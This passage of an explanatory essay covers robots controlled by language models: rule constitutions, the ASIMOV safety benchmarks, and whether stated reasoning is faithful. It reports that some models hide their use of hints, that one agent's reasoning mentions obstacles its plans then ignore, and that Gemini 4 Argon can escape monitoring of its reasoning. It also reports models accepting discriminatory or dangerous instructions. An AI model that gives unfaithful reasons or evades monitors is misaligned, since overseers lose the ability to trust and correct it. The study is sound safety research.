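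*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns of this danger for trust repair in general. If a robot makes a convincing attempt to repair trust but can't do the task any better than before, people are likely to rely on it when they shouldn't and could be physically harmed.

One reply is that people do not give up their moral judgment when they hear a justification. According to the preprint, they still blame the robot for what it did, so they could complain or demand a change to its rules. Another reply is that a robot's later conduct can expose a false reason, as with the vacuum cleaner that cited the sleeping baby when its battery was low. If the care robot says nothing when the father leaves the gas on, he will have reason to doubt that it puts safety first.

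This check only works for people who see the robot make several decisions. Alex stays in the rented house for only one holiday, and so couldn't find out whether the robot's concern about robberies was real. An experiment could test how well the check works for people who do see several decisions. Two robots would give the same justification, but only one would be programmed with the value it cites. Participants would then watch both make further choices and decide which to rely on. If they still trusted both equally after the one without the value had repeatedly contradicted its justification, their trust would depend more on what the robots said than on what they did.

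A designer can also give people a say before a conflict arises. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) recommend that robots balance automation with user involvement when they manage conflicts. The care robot could have asked the father beforehand what it should tell his daughter if he ever fell. He might still be annoyed when the robot followed his instruction, but it could cite that instruction to justify its choice, and he would be able to tell whether he had given it.

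## Robots run by language models under written rules

The care robot ranked the father's safety above his secret, and a programmer would have had to build that ranking in. If a language model controlled the robot, the father could write the rule himself in plain English: "Tell my daughter if I fall, and keep everything else to yourself." Google DeepMind makes robot-control models called Gemini Robotics, and its researchers have tested long lists of English rules, which they call constitutions. Some of these models also output their reasoning as text before the robot moves. That text is a faithful explanation of the movement only if the reasoning led to it.

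### From an instruction to a movement

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system of two models. A planning model takes in images and words and produces words. A vision-language-action model, or action model for short, is a neural network that takes camera images and instructions in words and outputs robot movements. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the two models work together like this:

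1. With the user's permission, the planning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and decides which clothes to pack.
2. It sends the action model a short instruction, such as to put the rain jacket in the suitcase.
3. The action model breaks this into pieces that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It may write out even smaller steps, such as moving the gripper to the left.
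4. It turns these steps into movements.
5. The planning model checks whether the step has succeeded and sends the next instruction.

Unlike a BDI program, a language model has no explicit records of its beliefs and plans. Any beliefs it has about the bedroom are spread across the numbers inside a neural network, and people can directly read only the text it writes.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a version of Gemini Robotics that can control an entire humanoid. Its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can pass instructions to any action model a developer connects. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model can reason about the next step while the robot is still moving. It also estimates from video how far a task has progressed. When sorting video frames into five bands, from 0–20% complete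 to 80–100%, it was right only 57.4% of the time, so the robot's reports of its progress could often be wrong.

### Where the constitution enters

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put the constitution at the start of the model's prompt, followed by an image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction. The model has to determine whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef with a customer waiting is instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model labels this a violation because of the fire hazard, suggests turning off the stove first, and cites the rule about identifying potential hazards.

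The researchers propose that a separate "safety brain" run this check on every instruction the main model sends to the robot's body and on every reply it gives the user. They did not build this module, but they tested the check on dangerous commands in seven driving situations. With some constitutions, the checking model rejected every command it should have. It did equally well without a constitution when prompted to reason in steps and treat the situation as real. The test is too small to show how much the constitutions helped.

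### Generating rules from imagined accidents

Asimov's laws are too abstract to give a robot much guidance about a particular kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues therefore generate rules from specific scenes:

1. They take a random frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. A Gemini model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
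3. An image generator makes the change.
4. The Gemini model invents several situations to go with the new picture. For each, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones.

A chainsaw was added to one of the pictures. A demolition robot might reasonably use it to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the table should not. One of the resulting rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

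This process produces far too many rules, and many of them overlap. In the merging method that worked best, a program goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if the rule isn't already covered and creates no ethical conflict. A language model can then revise the constitution by generating a case in which a rule would give the wrong answer, amending the rule to handle that case, and repeating this until it finds no more such cases. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot following it might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

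Ten rounds of amendments lengthened one constitution of 128 rules from 12,520 characters to 297,982, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues argue that constitutions are useful because people can read and edit them, and they want people to review each one before using it. They acknowledge that this one is very long for a person to analyse, and its length also slows the model down.

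A shorter constitution, with 64 rules, is easier to judge. It requires the robot to respect people's privacy, which would cover the hospital letter if the model identified it as private. It also requires consent before any action, which would be a problem if the father had collapsed and could not answer. The first rule, which gives priority to human safety and well-being, would probably settle that case.

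The harmless fall in the kitchen is more difficult. The father is unhurt, so the safety rule does not clearly settle the case. One rule requires the robot to respect privacy, another requires it to report concerns to "the appropriate personnel", and the list doesn't rank them. ShopWorld's priorities and weights would at least have determined which of the two to break. The language model has to choose, and the constitution doesn't specify how. Sermanet and colleagues accept that their constitutions may contain conflicts and leave the problem to future work.

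### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The same process produces some of the test questions in a benchmark called ASIMOV. Other questions come from injury reports from American hospitals and from invented dilemmas. The evaluation set contains 2,273 actions or instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. A model's score is the share of its verdicts that match the human labels.

The researchers also ran the test in an "adversary" mode, in which they told the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution strictly. This shows how much the rules contribute when the model's own judgement is unreliable. The table gives some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

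| Rules | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, after two amendments | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |

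The abstract reports a top score of 84.3%, the average of the two modes. In normal mode, the longest constitution beat having no rules by only 4.1 percentage points. That comparison is also uneven, because the model without rules was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The researchers compared 339 constitutions on these questions, so the top score is probably a little too high. Amendments don't always help, since they made the Three Laws perform worse.

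The adversary scores are the best evidence that the rules affect the verdicts. A model told to reverse its judgement still gave mostly acceptable answers when it had detailed rules to apply. But this does not show that the rule a model cites is the one that caused its verdict. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana and cited a rule about fragile items. The researchers could test whether that rule caused the refusal by deleting it and asking again. If the model still refused, the citation would be a rationalisation, unless another rule covered the same case.

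In the printed example about the stove, the verdict comes before the reason. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the sentence about the fire hazard cannot have helped produce the verdict, though it may still accurately describe what did.

### From ASIMOV-2.0 to the newest tests

Google DeepMind has since released three more versions of the benchmark.

| Version | Date | What it tests |
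|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | March 2025 | Whether a model recognises undesirable instructions |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | September 2025 | Whether it understands injury risks and the limits of a robot's body |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | July 2026 | Whether a planning model supervises an action model safely |
| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | November 2026 | Whether a model refuses unsafe requests that somebody has disguised |

In one question from ASIMOV-2.0, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to predict the most likely injury, its severity, and the effect of telling the grandmother. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but the best model judged the effect of an action correctly only 74% of the time.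 Judging effects is at least as important for a robot, because it has to choose what to do.

Another part of the test gives the model a limit, such as never lifting more than 20 kilograms, and asks it to point to the pictured objects it may handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These were leading models in September 2025, but their developers have since replaced them.

ASIMOV-Agentic comes closer to a working robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether the planning model refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot in an emergency, keeps the action model from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and asks a person when something is unclear. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and let it continue only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that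 stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because passing it doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site.

As of November 2026, the newest version is Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, supervises the robot's decisions. To avoid hazards, the system also checks the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. In Google DeepMind's tests, the robot's rate of finishing tasks safely rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, but these gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates.

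News reports give different scores on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Infobae gives 99.5% for Argon and 82% for ER 2, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays an article in Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. The two outlets may be quoting different measures. Both sets of figures come from the company, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

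### Tests from outside the company

Most of these questions are about injuries rather than social violations, such as reading a private letter to guests. EgoNormia, a benchmark that Rezaei and colleagues published in 2025, is more relevant to social norms. It uses 1,853 videos filmed from a participant's point of view. For each video, a model has to choose the appropriate next action and the right justification for it. The norms include privacy, politeness and personal distance. The best vision-language model scored 45%, compared with 92% for people. The tests were done in early 2025 on models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so the gap may have narrowed considerably since then.

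Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, examined how language models would have robots treat different people. They found direct discrimination in tasks such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how close to stand and assigning work. For example, models labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. Models also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, including ones to take away people's mobility aids.

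That study, first released as a preprint in 2024, tested models including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Newer models may refuse more, judging by the company's scores for Argon. However, a refusal score doesn't measure discrimination. A robot could refuse every dangerous order and still stand further away from disabled people than from others, and it would explain why only if someone noticed and asked.

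Models can also recognise a problem without acting on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that on the AGENTSAFE benchmark, even models that perceived hazards well refused almost no hazardous instructions. On another benchmark, IS-Bench, which tests agents in 161 household scenarios, prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task.

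Action models add their own risks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which Fan and colleagues checked simulated robots against safety rules written in temporal logic, the notation that ShopWorld uses. Robots that succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were still unsafe in 18–28% of attempts. In another set of simulated tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. Checking only the instruction against a constitution would miss such violations. For example, the instruction "Put the kettle on the table" breaks no rule, but the arm could swing the kettle past a child's face while carrying it out.

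### Whether the stated reason moved the robot

Suppose a robot writes, "A guest is here and the letter is private, so I will put it down", and then puts the letter down. A researcher can test whether the text influenced the action by returning the robot to the same scene, changing the text to say that only the owner is present, and letting the model continue from there. If the robot reads the letter aloud, the text influenced what it did. If it still puts the letter down, something else was enough to make it do so, perhaps the guest's face in the camera image.

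The researcher would need to run each version several times, because these models don't always act the same way twice. A rewording that keeps the meaning is a useful control, since it should not change the action. Even a clear result has limits, because a robot that follows the altered text may also have acted on other factors that it never wrote down, while one that ignores the text may have seen the guest and corrected an obvious mistake.

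Robots that reason in words before they move have passed weaker versions of this test. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the robot made much more progress on multi-step tasks when it wrote down its thoughts first. The model breaks a broad instruction into small steps and then converts the steps into movements, so the words probably guide the arm. But in the published thoughts, the robot mostly describes its next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand. This would help an onlooker predict its movements, but the robot doesn't explain why it should pick up the ball or mention any norm.

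*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski et al., 2024) came closer to fully testing whether a robot acts on its stated reasoning. People could correct the robot's behaviour by correcting its reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that its movements followed the words. However, experiments in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) suggest that learning to write such reasoning improves how a model represents a scene, and that much of the benefit remains when the robot skips the writing to save time. A robot that writes out its reasoning may therefore act well without relying on those particular words.

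*When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that discussed obstacles in its written reasoning and then made plans that ignored them. If a robot wrote that it would go round a child and then drove straight ahead, its written reasoning would be worse than none, because a parent who read it would see no reason to step in.

An example from Jindal and colleagues shows how easily someone could misread such reasoning. A robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the user asks it to point to the items it may touch in a picture of a smoking rope. The model writes that it must avoid the glowing part of the rope, then points to that part. The first line of its reasoning explains the error, because there the model misreads the request as asking for objects that violate the rule. The sentence about avoiding the hot part would have been misleading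 if the robot had given only that as its reason.

The researchers then trained a model on 200 examples in which the reasoning lists every object and marks whether the rule allows the robot to touch it. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the major models they compared it with, and its reasoning was half as long. They describe the result as interpretable and transparent, but they measured only how often it broke the limits, how much it wrote and how accurately it pointed. In the last stage of training, they added a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects, which trains the model to point correctly but not to follow its own list. They could test whether the model follows its list by changing "allowed" to "forbidden" for one object and checking whether the model stops pointing to it.

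### What is known about language models' reasoning

Researchers outside robotics have studied this question for longer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but newer ones still have the problem.

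In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that someone reading the model's reasoning is less able to tell what it is doing. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but differs from it, because reasoning can produce an action and still be too brief or cryptic to follow. The finding matters for robots because people already use general models to control them. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robot safety, credits Astra's release with increasing interest in this approach.

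Argon, the model that supervises Gemini Robotics 2.5, has a similar weakness. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but it can often escape monitoring of that reasoning when it has an incentive to. Escaping monitoring makes it worse at hard tasks.

That last detail is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the model depends on its written reasoning when a problem is difficult. But most questions people ask a home robot are not difficult in this sense. A model as capable as Argon can probably recognise that a hospital letter is private without writing anything down, so what it writes about the letter may have no effect on its decision. If so, its stated reasons would be least reliable for the everyday decisions that a family is most likely to ask about.

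### Letting a formal planner decide

One way around the problem is a hybrid design, in which a formal planner chooses the action and a language model only puts the reason into words. If the owner asked why the robot had stopped reading, the planner would supply a record showing that helpers must not disclose a host's secrets to guests, that the aunt is a guest, and that the letter is secret. The language model would turn this record into a sentence.

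| What the robot says | How it compares with the record |
|---|---|
| "I stopped because your aunt is here and the letter is private." | It matches. |
| "I stopped because the letter is private." | It leaves out the aunt, so the owner may think the robot will never read the letter aloud. |
| "I stopped because I didn't want to embarrass you." | It adds a motive that the planner doesn't have. |

This design stops the language model from changing what the robot does, and the recorded reasons are the ones that determined the action. The robot could also talk much more naturally than the ShopWorld robot, which accepted only set phrases.

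The wording still needs checking because the second and third sentences sound as good as the first. A program could translate each sentence back into formulas and compare them with the record, but language models still make mistakes when they translate English into temporal logic. A more cautious designer could print the rule and the facts from a fixed template and use the language model only for the follow-up conversation.

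The design also brings back the planner's limitations. Somebody has to write the rules in a formal language, planning slows down as the number of objects grows, and the robot still has to recognise that the aunt is a guest. If an action model carries out the planner's decisions, the record covers only the decisions. The robot could use it to explain why it moved the kettle, but not why its arm passed so close to the child.

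A less restrictive hybrid lets the language model choose actions and applies formal checks to them. *LEASH* describes a safety layer in which the planning model and three separate gates all use the same safety policy. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes other systems that use temporal logic to monitor a robot and block unsafe actions. The robot can faithfully explain why an action was blocked by citing the rule that blocked it. If the monitor allows an action, that shows only that no rule forbade it, and the explanation of why the robot chose it is still whatever the language model writes.

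Blocking also interrupts the task, which is not always safe. Suppose a robot is frying an egg when the doorbell rings, and it leaves the pan on the lit hob to answer the door. A monitor that checks instructions would allow them all, because none was dangerous. A monitor that froze the robot when the pan began to smoke would leave the pan on the heat. The robot would need a rule to turn off the hob as well as a rule to stop.

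A designer could reserve the formal planner for the few decisions where a false reason would do the most damage, such as disclosing secrets, giving medicine or acting without consent, and leave the rest to the language model. The robot would need to make clear which kind of answer it was giving. If it said "My rules did not allow it" about a decision the planner made, the owner could inspect the record of that decision. Asked about a choice the language model made, such as its route round the sofa, the robot could say, "This is my best description of why I did it."
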